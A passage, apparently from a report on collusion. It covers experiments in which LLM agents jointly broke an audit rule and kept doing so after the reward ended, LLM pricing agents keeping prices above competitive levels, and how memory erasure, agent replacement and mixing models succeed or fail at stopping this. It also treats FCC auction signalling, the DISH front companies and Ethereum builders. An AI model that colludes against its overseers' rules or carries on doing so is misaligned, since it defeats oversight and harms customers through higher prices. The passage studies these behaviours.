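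When the audit message told agents which rule they had broken, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded less in all 15 histories, although the penalty was the same size as before. The explanation had much less effect on the other two models.

### Replacing one agent

Cahyono replaced an agent by erasing its memory, so a fresh agent took over under the same name. The other agent kept its memory, and neither learned of the change.

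| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward off** | | | |
| Remaining agent's verdicts that were acceptances | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Newcomer's verdicts that were acceptances | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward on: episodes in which both accepted** | | | |
| Neither agent replaced | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| One replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| **Reward on: runs in which collusion re-formed within five episodes** | | | |
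| One replaced | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted, so no pair colluded. But the remaining agent still broke the rule in more than half of its verdicts. An operator who looked only for episodes where both agents accepted would think replacement had solved the problem. If that operator later paired two agents like the remaining one, the collusion would probably resume at once.

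With the reward on, the newcomer always rejected in the first episode, then learned from losing points that accepting was the better choice. Collusion returned faster when one GPT-6-Luna or Gemini agent remained than it formed between two new ones. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within four episodes, so keeping one DeepSeek agent could not have sped this up much.

For GPT-6-Luna, most of the extra speed came from the remaining agent's habit of accepting. It accepted 75% of the time and the newcomer 40%. If the two had decided independently, both would have accepted in about 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. Two fresh agents each accepted 31% of the time, so both would have accepted in about 10% of episodes by the same calculation, and the actual figure was 12%. The newcomer did not accept significantly more often than these fresh agents. Gemini newcomers did accept more often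 beside an experienced colluder (49%) than beside another fresh agent (22%).

Perpetrator displacement occurs when the newcomer takes up collusion. Replacement still reduced collusion over the five episodes, by more than half for GPT-6-Luna, by about half for Gemini and by a fifth for DeepSeek. The runs were too short to show how much of this reduction would last.

### Erasing memory and repairing the channel

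When the reward stopped and both agents lost their memory, collusion ended in every history. Erasing only part of the memory gave mixed results.

| Removed from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Deleting old messages stopped collusion completely in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek, so an operator that tested the measure only on GPT-6-Luna could wrongly expect it to work on other models. Even among Gemini pairs, the effect depended on how the collusion had started. Without their old messages, pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for the others, presumably because the agreement also appeared elsewhere in their memory.

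A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the agents relied on their memory of the rewarded period. After the reward stopped, pairs with a full memory colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Pairs whose memory held only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and in none of the next five, when the rewarded episodes were no longer in their memory.

Making the rule possible to follow nearly eliminated the acceptance of faulty work in all three models, without erasing anything. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work on Bob's side. Of 45 faulty pieces per model, colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents accepted none, and colluding Gemini agents accepted 2. Agents with no memory accepted none. Once Alice could read the full log, obeying the rule no longer conflicted with earning the reward. The test covered only faulty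 work, so it does not show whether Alice would insist on a full log if Bob sent a summary of work that looked sound.

### How far the results reach

Accepting a good summary is a fairly reasonable response to an impossible rule. Cahyono agrees, and thinks the real problem is that the behaviour persists after the reward has ended. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour is collusion. Only 9 of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement, and none of those involved GPT-6-Luna. An agent gains 10 points by accepting correct work whatever its partner does, so the agents may each have learned separately that they could ignore the rule. That would explain why one carried on when its new partner refused to join in. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers, so a price-fixing seller in the same position might give up sooner.

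The pairs had relaxed one rule, but they mostly respected the others and did not go on to worse conduct. In a test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked agents whether they had received their partner's complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Colluding agents answered honestly all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance anyway, they accepted 2 of 27 faulty pieces.

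The main results come from one game and from pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer might stop colluding more easily. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents searched databases instead of checking code. Collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when the agents were told it had ended. The agents kept a full transcript of their actions, and agents that store only summaries may behave differently.

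### A newcomer of a different model

An operator could also replace a colluding agent with a different model. This might help, because Aharon and colleagues found that, without messages, models from the same family coordinate better than models from different families. But when Cahyono tested all six combinations of remaining agent and newcomer with the reward on, collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs.

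| Remaining agent | Newcomer | Re-formed with one agent replaced | Re-formed with both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The overall rate of 77% is slightly higher than the 72% for newcomers of the same model, so changing the model did not help on average. But the choice of newcomer mattered a good deal. Collusion resumed in 7 of 15 runs when a Gemini agent was paired with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer, compared with 13 of 15 when it was paired with another Gemini. A GPT-6-Luna agent was more likely to collude again with a DeepSeek newcomer than with another GPT-6-Luna. DeepSeek agents are quick to accept collusion, whoever their partner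 is. An operator would do better to choose a model that follows the rule under pressure than one that is merely different.

### Mixing sellers in a pricing game

Agents that set prices differ in more than their underlying model. Keppo and colleagues first worked out which differences should matter if sellers keep prices high only because they fear a price war. Let C be a seller's profit per round while both collude, D its profit in a round when it undercuts its rival, and N its profit when both compete. Let ρ be the chance that the rival notices the undercutting. Collusion can last only if each seller values next round's profit, relative to this round's, by at least

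(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

Suppose C is 10, D is 15 and N is 6. If the rival always notices undercutting, the threshold is 5/9, or 0.56. If it notices only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 5/6, or 0.83, because a seller is more likely to undercut without being noticed. One impatient seller, or one that cannot see its rival's prices, can therefore end the collusion.

They then ran the game with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and up to 1,000 rounds. The 22% markup of two patient sellers fell to 10% when one of them considered only the current round, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Prices never settled when the model was paired with a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had finished learning and 8% above if it was still learning. The language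 model tried to hold prices steady, but the program did not do the same.

Mixing a large and a small model barely lowered prices, but they took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for identical sellers.

These effects also depend on the model. In a shorter check with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers ended up charging 57% above the competitive price. The figure was 36% when one seller was impatient and 42% when one lacked data. These differences between sellers cut the markup by about a third and a quarter, respectively, compared with more than half in the main experiment.

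### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also report that prices fell to 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% with five. These percentages understate the markup, because they use the competitive price for two sellers throughout. In this game, the competitive price is

1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where 1 is the cost of the product and s is the share of potential customers that each seller serves. With two sellers, s is 0.47 and the price is $1.47. With four, s is about 0.25 and the price is $1.33, the figure that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives for the same demand and costs. The last column of the table uses the correct price for each number of sellers.

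| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Reported markup | Recalculated markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

The three sellers reached the monopoly price for their market, $2.00. Four sellers priced about as far above the competitive level as two did. Five sellers never settled on a common price, and their $1.51 is the average of the lowest price at the end of each run, so most customers faced higher prices. Adding sellers seems to make collusion harder, but even with five, prices were not close to the competitive level.

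Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, added an active entrant that behaves randomly. This entrant lowered prices more than either a warning in the instructions or a system of expected damages did. Prices fell below the equilibrium for a market with such an entrant, so the extra competition alone would not explain the full drop. Like the Q-learning program, a random seller gives the others nothing stable to follow. Garra regards the evidence as preliminary.

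### Mixing suppliers

Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers earned.

Markets of identical Claude sellers earned 79% of it, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers earned none, but their customers did not benefit, because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that lost sales cancelled the gain. Something similar happened when Cahyono replaced one firm in three small pricing markets. The new firm opened near the highest price it could charge, and the collusive price broke down because prices rose.

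Mixing models did not significantly change the average amount of collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others raised theirs in response. Markets with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each supplier was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A rule that required models from two suppliers could therefore raise prices, depending on which two the sellers chose.

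In the mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, because they charged a few cents less and took its customers. An authority that assumed the most profitable seller was the ringleader would remove a DeepSeek seller and leave Gemini, which was keeping prices high.

Lee's models were small and did little reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently. However, Lee describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. When choosing how much to produce, pairs of models from different suppliers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

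### Why a count of suppliers can mislead

Models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, and a regulator counting suppliers would have treated them as independent.

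Shared errors weaken any system in which models are supposed to check each other. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

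Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On one set of questions, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If a regulator applied the 0.5 limit from *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* to errors like these, these three leading models would exceed it even though they come from different suppliers.

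Supplier diversity helps with some tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs by majority vote and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the expected gain overall, but less than 30% when all five came from the same model. Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

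In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models give nearly interchangeable answers to creative questions. They found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the original test for similarity simply because they answered the same question. They do not conclude that the models are diverse, and when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. A different prompt increased the variety, so an operator may be able to get more diverse answers without changing suppliers.

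These studies measure errors and writing, but agents that make different errors may still collude. Mixing large and small models may not prevent collusion, even though Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones (a correlation of only 0.07). In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, a large and a small model still colluded as sellers. Those two models came from the same family, so a pair from different families might have colluded less successfully. To find out, a regulator would have to test the models together in the market where firms plan to use them.

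## Talk bans and small-business discounts in US spectrum auctions

Companies need licences to run mobile networks on particular radio frequencies in the United States, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has sold many of these licences at auction since 1994. The FCC bans rival bidders from discussing their plans, and it gives small businesses a discount so that more kinds of company can own licences. Some bidders still signalled to each other through their bids, and one large company financed two small businesses that claimed $3.3 billion in discounts.

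### Why bidders share the licences

The FCC usually sells hundreds of licences at once, in rounds. In each round, a company can raise the highest bid on any licence it is eligible to win. The auction ends when a round passes without a new bid on any licence, so a company outbid in one city can switch to another. In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round, so rivals could watch and respond to each other's moves.

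Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, use a small example to explain why bidders gain by sharing. Two companies bid for two identical licences. Each company values both licences equally, at anything from $0 to $100, and knows only its own value. Take a company that values each licence at $80. If it holds out for both, the price rises until the rival gives up. Averaged over all the values the rival might have, the company's expected profit is

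2 × (80² / 2) / 100 = $64

If each company instead settles for one licence at the start, the price stays at zero and this company makes $80. Sharing is likewise the better choice for any value below $100. Both companies therefore cut their demand immediately, and the government earns nothing.

In a real auction, the licences differ and the companies have to work out who gets which. They can't simply talk about it, because the FCC forbids bidders that have applied for the same markets to discuss or disclose their bidding strategies (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). Bidders must also declare any partnerships or agreements they have made.

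### Messages in the last three digits

The DEF auction ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences, one for each of three frequency blocks (D, E and F) in 493 numbered markets. Companies bid in whole dollars, often in the hundreds of thousands or more, so they could choose the last three digits at almost no cost. Some companies used those digits to give a market's number, a practice Cramton and Schwartz call code bidding.

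Two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, both wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
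| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had led in Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24. When US West outbid it there, McLeod could tell from the last three digits of the bid that this was a punishment for bidding on Rochester. McLeod retook Waterloo by bidding $58,000 more than it had before, then bid on Rochester again. US West repeated the punishment in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

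The digits made the threat clearer, but a bidder could threaten a rival without them. When NextWave outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast raised the price in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave had to bid $256,000 more than before to get Harrisburg back, and it let NorthCoast have Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and identified 37 episodes of retaliation. Bidders got the licence they wanted at about the same rate with codes (12 of 23 episodes) as without them (7 of 14). These counts are rough, because the researchers left out ambiguous cases and looked for retaliation without codes only after round 40. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

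AT&T used a code early in the auction and then switched to retaliating without one. Cramton and Schwartz suspect it switched to avoid attracting the FCC's attention. If so, this was tactical displacement before the FCC had changed the rules.

### What the signals did to prices

Cramton and Schwartz estimated what each licence won through signalling would have sold for without it, using features such as local population growth and the number of early bidders. Together, these licences sold for only about $12 million to $17 million less than predicted, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The punishments also raised prices in other markets by about $5.5 million.

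But this method probably misses most of any effect that signalling had on prices. Companies signalled where they faced a determined rival, and prices in those markets were likely to be high anyway. The threat of retaliation could also have kept rivals away from licences for which nobody had to signal.

The researchers therefore also compared companies. Six bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks, after adjusting for differences between markets, they paid $3.06 per resident, 31% less than the $4.41 the others paid. The paper's figure is 36% because it divides the gap by the midpoint of the two prices, although its conclusion gives 25%. On the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, the adjusted gap was 16%.

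This comparison may overstate the effect. The six companies could have paid less for other reasons, such as being more willing to abandon an expensive licence. The government's loss is therefore somewhere between a trivial sum and a substantial share of the revenue from two of the three blocks.

### Fewer amounts, then no names

The FCC soon stopped bidders from typing in their own amounts. Under "click-box" bidding, they chose from a menu of typically nine amounts, the highest being 80% to 90% above the current bid. The FCC also allowed each bidder to withdraw bids in no more than two rounds. In the earlier DEF auction, a company could warn a rival by outbidding it and then withdrawing, or make a peace offering by withdrawing from a licence the rival wanted.

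These limits did little harm to honest bidders. Bidders could no longer raise a bid by a very large amount, and a company that had won only part of the territory it needed had fewer chances to back out. But the menu also protected them from typing errors, such as the extra zero that had led several bidders to bid ten times what they intended.

There is little sign that bidders moved the code to the menu of bid amounts, because almost everyone chose the lowest amount. In theory they could have, since three choices from nine amounts give 729 combinations, enough to identify any of 493 markets. The table uses Bajari and Yeo's figures for four large auctions. The last column gives their strictest count of possible retaliation in the two auctions where they looked for it.

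| Auction | Amounts allowed | Bidders' names | Bids at the minimum | Possible retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any above the minimum | Published | 51.3% | – |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Nine | Published | 98.9% | – |
| AWS-1, 2006 | Nine | Published | 98.5% | 38 episodes |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | One to three | Hidden | 99.97% | 17 episodes |

Bidders continued to retaliate without codes after click-box bidding began. In the AWS-1 auction, T-Mobile led in Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile made no other bids. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and did not bid on Hawaii again. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Gregory Rose and Mark Lloyd studied ten years of FCC auctions and concluded that established companies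 used signals to keep prices down and blocked new entrants.

Not all of this can be counted as displacement caused by the menus, because bidders had already retaliated without codes in 1996 and the menus did not restrict that method. Nobody has measured how much of the later retaliation replaced code bidding. Similarly, nobody knows how many of the coded messages replaced conversations prevented by the original ban on talking, because the FCC had no comparable auction in which bidders were free to talk.

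Hiding the bidders' names did more to prevent coordination, because a company can't easily punish a rival it can't identify. The FCC almost hid them in 2006. It had decided to publish names only if bidders were eligible to buy at least three times as much spectrum as was for sale, and it published them because the ratio was 3.04. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, it published only the highest bid on each licence until the auction was over.

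This was a bigger sacrifice for honest bidders. MetroPCS argued that it would hurt small companies, whose lenders are more confident about a licence's value when they can see that an established company wants it too. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that secrecy would make the auction less efficient. MetroPCS and AT&T both had a stake in the rules, and Bajari and Yeo did not measure either effect.

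Possible retaliation fell from about 23 episodes per 10,000 bids in 2006 to 5 in 2008. Since bidders could not see their rivals' identities in 2008, many of the remaining episodes were probably coincidences, and some of those in 2006 may have been too. The two auctions also differed in their licences, bidders and minimum prices. Bajari and Yeo conclude that the new rules seem to have made collusion harder, but acknowledge that bidders may have found less obvious ways to collude.

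Cramton and Schwartz favoured stronger competition as a remedy. Citing the F block, they suggested the FCC could have offered its small-business preferences on the D and E blocks too. But such discounts make it profitable for larger firms to look like small businesses.

### Two new companies with the same investor

When Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, it told the FCC to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses and companies owned by women and members of minority groups, and to prevent "unjust enrichment". In the AWS-3 auction, which ran from November 2014 to January 2015, a company with average annual revenue of up to $15 million could get 25% off its winning bids. It could therefore beat a large company's bid of $99 million by bidding $100 million, and pay only $75 million.

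Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless were two of the biggest winners. According to Judge Pillard (2017), in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, their founders set up SNR 14 days before the application deadline and Northstar 8 days before it. Neither company had any revenue, officers or directors when it applied. DISH, a satellite television company with annual revenue of about $13 billion, indirectly owned 85% of each and supplied about 98% of the money for their winning bids.

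Northstar and SNR together won 702 of the 1,614 licences with bids of $13.3 billion, and claimed credits that would have reduced their bill to about $10 billion. Northstar claimed $1.9 billion in credits and SNR $1.4 billion, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders*.

DISH, SNR and Northstar did not need codes because they had declared an agreement that let them coordinate their bids. The FCC found that SNR and Northstar did not compete with each other. For example, SNR had led the bidding for one licence since round 77 but withdrew in round 238, which made it liable for an $11 million payment. In the next round, Northstar took the lead with a bid $11 million lower. SNR's other owners lost money on this exchange, but the two companies' combined bill stayed the same, which would make sense if both were bidding for DISH.

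### The test of control

The FCC adds the revenue of any company that controls a bidder to the bidder's own. Control can be legal or *de facto*, meaning that one company runs another in practice, whatever their documents say. To judge *de facto* control, the FCC asks six questions from a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*. It applied them to DISH's original agreements in 2015 and to revised ones in 2020. Judge Millett (2022) reviews both decisions in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*.

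| Question | Original agreements | Revised agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs daily operations? | DISH managed almost everything | DISH no longer managed the companies, but the FCC still had some concerns |
| Who hires and dismisses staff? | DISH had to approve pay above $200,000 | Resolved |
| Can the company freely use its equipment? | DISH could choose the technology | Resolved |
| Who pays the expenses? | DISH, with other borrowing limited to $25 million | DISH could veto any significant borrowing |
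| Who receives the profits? | DISH, until the companies repaid billions in loans | Mostly DISH, through $500 million in debt per company and dividends on billions in shares |
| Who decides policy? | DISH | DISH, because it could block borrowing and the leasing of licences |

The FCC also examines whether an investor has left a small company with little choice but to sell. Under the original agreements, five years after getting their licences, SNR and Northstar each had one 30-day period when they could make DISH buy them out at a guaranteed profit. If they declined, they would have to repay billions of dollars two years later. They could not borrow enough elsewhere to build a network, and DISH could stop them from selling to anyone else. Five years was also the earliest a small business could sell to a large one without paying a penalty to the FCC.

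In August 2015, the FCC refused both companies the credits because it concluded that DISH controlled them. The companies then bought some of the licences at full price and defaulted on others. For the defaulted licences, they owed any amount by which the resale price fell below their bids, plus a penalty of up to 15% of those bids. They made interim payments of more than $515 million.

### The defence and the courts

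SNR and Northstar said they had copied arrangements the FCC had already accepted. Its Wireless Bureau, which handles these applications, had approved discounts for two earlier companies, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS. In each case, a large mobile operator owned 85% of the company and managed it. In a petition to the Supreme Court, SNR and Northstar (2018) called the full Commission's guidance on control vague and scattered.

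The Bureau had marked each earlier application "granted" without giving reasons, and a lawyer drafting a new agreement could reasonably have treated their terms as safe. But the appeals court held in 2017 that unexplained staff decisions do not bind the Commission. It also found that the earlier agreements differed in important ways from the ones in dispute. Denali needed only one licence, for the Chicago area, and had ten years before its first loan payment. Its investor could refuse to buy it. Salmon had a detailed timetable for building its network and three chances to sell.

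The court upheld the finding of control, but ruled that the FCC had not warned the companies that it might deny them a chance to fix their agreements. It sent the case back to the FCC so that they could have that chance. The Department of Justice (2018) opposed the companies' petition to the Supreme Court, and by June 2018 the companies had submitted revised agreements to the FCC.

The revisions removed DISH's most visible powers, including its management contracts and its say over salaries. They also replaced much of the companies' debt with preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend, and gave each company two 90-day periods in which to sell itself to DISH. However, they gave DISH a new power to veto the leasing of licences. The companies' own expert thought leasing was one of the main ways they could survive independently.

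The FCC refused the credits again in 2020, and the appeals court upheld its decision in June 2022. Judge Millett agreed with the companies that the FCC had wrongly described them as tied to business plans made under DISH, but found the FCC's other reasons sufficient. DISH had shifted from managing the companies to controlling their money, so they would have passed a test that looked only at management.

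### Disclosed partners and false identities

SNR and Northstar were registered companies with some investors besides DISH, and they told the FCC about their links to DISH before the auction. This made them different from Sybil identities, whose common owner is hidden. Some opponents accused them of withholding important information, but the FCC rejected the accusation and let them keep any licences they paid for in full. The dispute was about whether the known facts amounted to control by DISH. With anonymous accounts, an authority would first have to discover that they were connected.

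The effect on a diversity requirement can still be similar. The FCC wanted licences to go to independent small businesses, but the discount gave a large company a reason to buy through small ones. The displacement here was in how the licences were bought. The discount probably shaped the arrangement, given when the companies were created and that they claimed the maximum discount, although DISH would probably have wanted spectrum anyway.

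Disclosure made the arrangement easier to stop, but the FCC checked eligibility in detail only after the auction. By then, the two companies had outbid others for 43.5% of the licences. The FCC protected the government's revenue by refusing the credits, but that did not show who would have won if DISH had bid only in its own name.

### Did small firms gain?

The two companies did not become independent competitors. In 2020, the FCC noted that their spectrum was still "lying fallow". DISH bought out nearly all of Northstar's other shareholders late that year, and SNR's owners exercised their right to sell to DISH in 2021. This fits the FCC's prediction, but by then the companies had also lost their discounts and paid large penalties, which gave their owners more reason to sell.

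In an earlier auction, in 1995–96, the FCC reserved the C block for small companies, but by 2008 only a handful of the winners were still independent mobile operators, according to Bajari and Yeo. Most had merged with larger operators, and others had sold their licences or defaulted. The largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt and later sold licences in 23 markets to Verizon for $3 billion. The owners of some small firms may have profited from such sales, but the licences went to large companies.

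When the FCC resold C- and F-block licences in Auction 35, Salmon won 18% of the spectrum and Alaska Native Wireless won 16%. A later lawsuit accused AT&T of using Alaska Native Wireless as a front. Bajari and Yeo cite an estimate by Cramton, Ingraham and Singer that AT&T's presence accounted for 58% of the final price of the licences reserved for small businesses. If that is right, genuine small businesses had to pay far more or go without licences. Most of the sales later fell through because NextWave kept its licences through bankruptcy proceedings.

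In 2015, the FCC disavowed any earlier staff approvals that conflicted with its reading of the control rules, so later applicants could not safely copy the arrangements approved in them. Neither appeals court ruling covers how genuine small businesses fared in the AWS-3 auction. The FCC said only that no participant had shown it was harmed by SNR's or Northstar's conduct.

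## Protecting validators and traders on Ethereum and Solana

The FCC gave small companies a discount to help them compete. On Ethereum, developers instead let small participants sell off the task at which large ones had an advantage. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers maintain without a bank. Anyone can help maintain the record by depositing 32 units of Ethereum's currency, ETH, and running a validator. Every 12 seconds, the software picks one validator at random to propose the next block of transactions, and other validators vote on whether to accept it.

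A validator that builds its own block decides which transactions go in and in what order. The order is worth money because many transactions are trades, and each trade changes the price for the next one. Automated traders, known as searchers, compete to get their trades into profitable positions in the block. Some profit by evening out prices between exchanges. Others carry out sandwich attacks, placing one trade before a victim's trade and another after it.

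Suppose a token costs $1.00 and its price rises by one cent for every 500 tokens that people buy. A trader orders 2,000 tokens, which would cost an average of $1.02 each. An attacker sees the pending order and buys 1,000 tokens first, at an average of $1.01. The trader then pays an average of $1.04, and the attacker then sells the 1,000 tokens at an average of $1.05. The attacker makes $40, and the trader overpays by the same amount.

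### How validators sell their blocks

Finding the most profitable order for transactions takes expertise and computing power. Ethereum's developers feared that large validators would earn more this way than small ones and use the extra income to grow until they dominated the network.

Under proposer-builder separation, specialised companies called builders do this work. Searchers and other traders send them transactions, and each builder assembles a full block and bids for the validator's slot. Builders submit their blocks to relays, which check them and hold them in escrow. The validator sees only the bids and a short summary of each block. It signs the highest bid, and the relay releases the full block. Because the validator commits before seeing the contents, it can't copy the builder's trades. A hobbyist who installs the MEV-Boost software can receive the same bids as a large company.

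The auctions began in September 2022, when Ethereum switched from miners, who competed using computing power, to validators. Heimbach, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, found that the share of blocks sold this way rose from about 20% on the first day to over 85% seven weeks later. The share had passed 92% by December 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026).

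Validators that sold their blocks earned much more than those that built their own. On most days up to March 2023, even a seller at the 25th percentile earned more than a self-builder at the 75th. On average, validators also received more than ten times what builders kept. Validators chose whether to sell, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the software picks proposers at random, so other differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

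### More relays, fewer builders

Flashbots, the company that developed MEV-Boost, ran a relay that handled more than half of all auctioned blocks from November 2022, but the relay's share of blocks had fallen to 23% by the end of March 2023. In April 2026, the five largest relays delivered about 94% of auctioned blocks and the largest delivered 32%, according to Zelcore, a wallet company. Zelcore's page also contains builder figures that conflict with newer data, so its relay figures may also be inaccurate.

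A common measure of concentration squares each company's market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 1, and four equal companies score 0.25. By Zelcore's figures, the relays score about 0.21, close to the lowest daily value that Heimbach and colleagues recorded in the early months (0.19) and far below the highest (0.80).

The trend among builders was the opposite. The table combines the early figures with figures from the survey *SoK* (2026), *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025), and Rated's *PBS Landscape*, an undated snapshot of about one day's blocks. The last concentration score is based on Rated's shares.

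| Period | Largest builders' share of blocks | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 – March 2023 | Top three: more than half | About 0.17 | Heimbach and colleagues |
| October 2023 – March 2024 | Top three: about 80% | – | *SoK* |
| September 2024 | Top two: 87.7% | – | *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* |
| January 2024 – April 2025 | Top three: 85.9% | 0.32 | *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* |
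| Undated snapshot | Top three: 96.0% | 0.37 | Rated |

Titan and Beaverbuild were the two leading builders in September 2024. Beaverbuild later moved into BuilderNet, a network that builds blocks inside secure hardware. *Boost+* (2026) puts BuilderNet's share at about 25%. In Rated's snapshot, Titan had 51%, BuilderNet had 30%, and Quasar, a newer builder, had 16%.

### How private orders favour the leading builder

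A builder's advantage comes mainly from transactions that its rivals never see. Traders can send orders straight to builders instead of putting them in the public queue. Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024) found in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* that by October 2024, these private orders supplied about 80% of the value of most blocks. They identified five sources of private orders that were each decisive in more than half of all auctions for over two weeks, meaning that the winning builder would have lost without that source.

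New builders find it hard to start because they need such orders to win auctions, but the people who hold the orders prefer builders that already win. Some require a minimum market share, partly because a builder can see the orders it receives and could exploit them.

Yang and colleagues measured what this costs validators. Suppose the best builder can make 1.0 ETH from a block, the second-best 0.8, and the winning bid is 0.78. The validator loses 0.02 ETH because the auction was not fully competitive, and another 0.20 because the second-best builder could not match the best. In sample weeks from April to December 2023, validators lost 0.5% to 1.7% of the value of their blocks to weak competition, and 5.6% to 11.5% because builders differed in how much they could make from a block.

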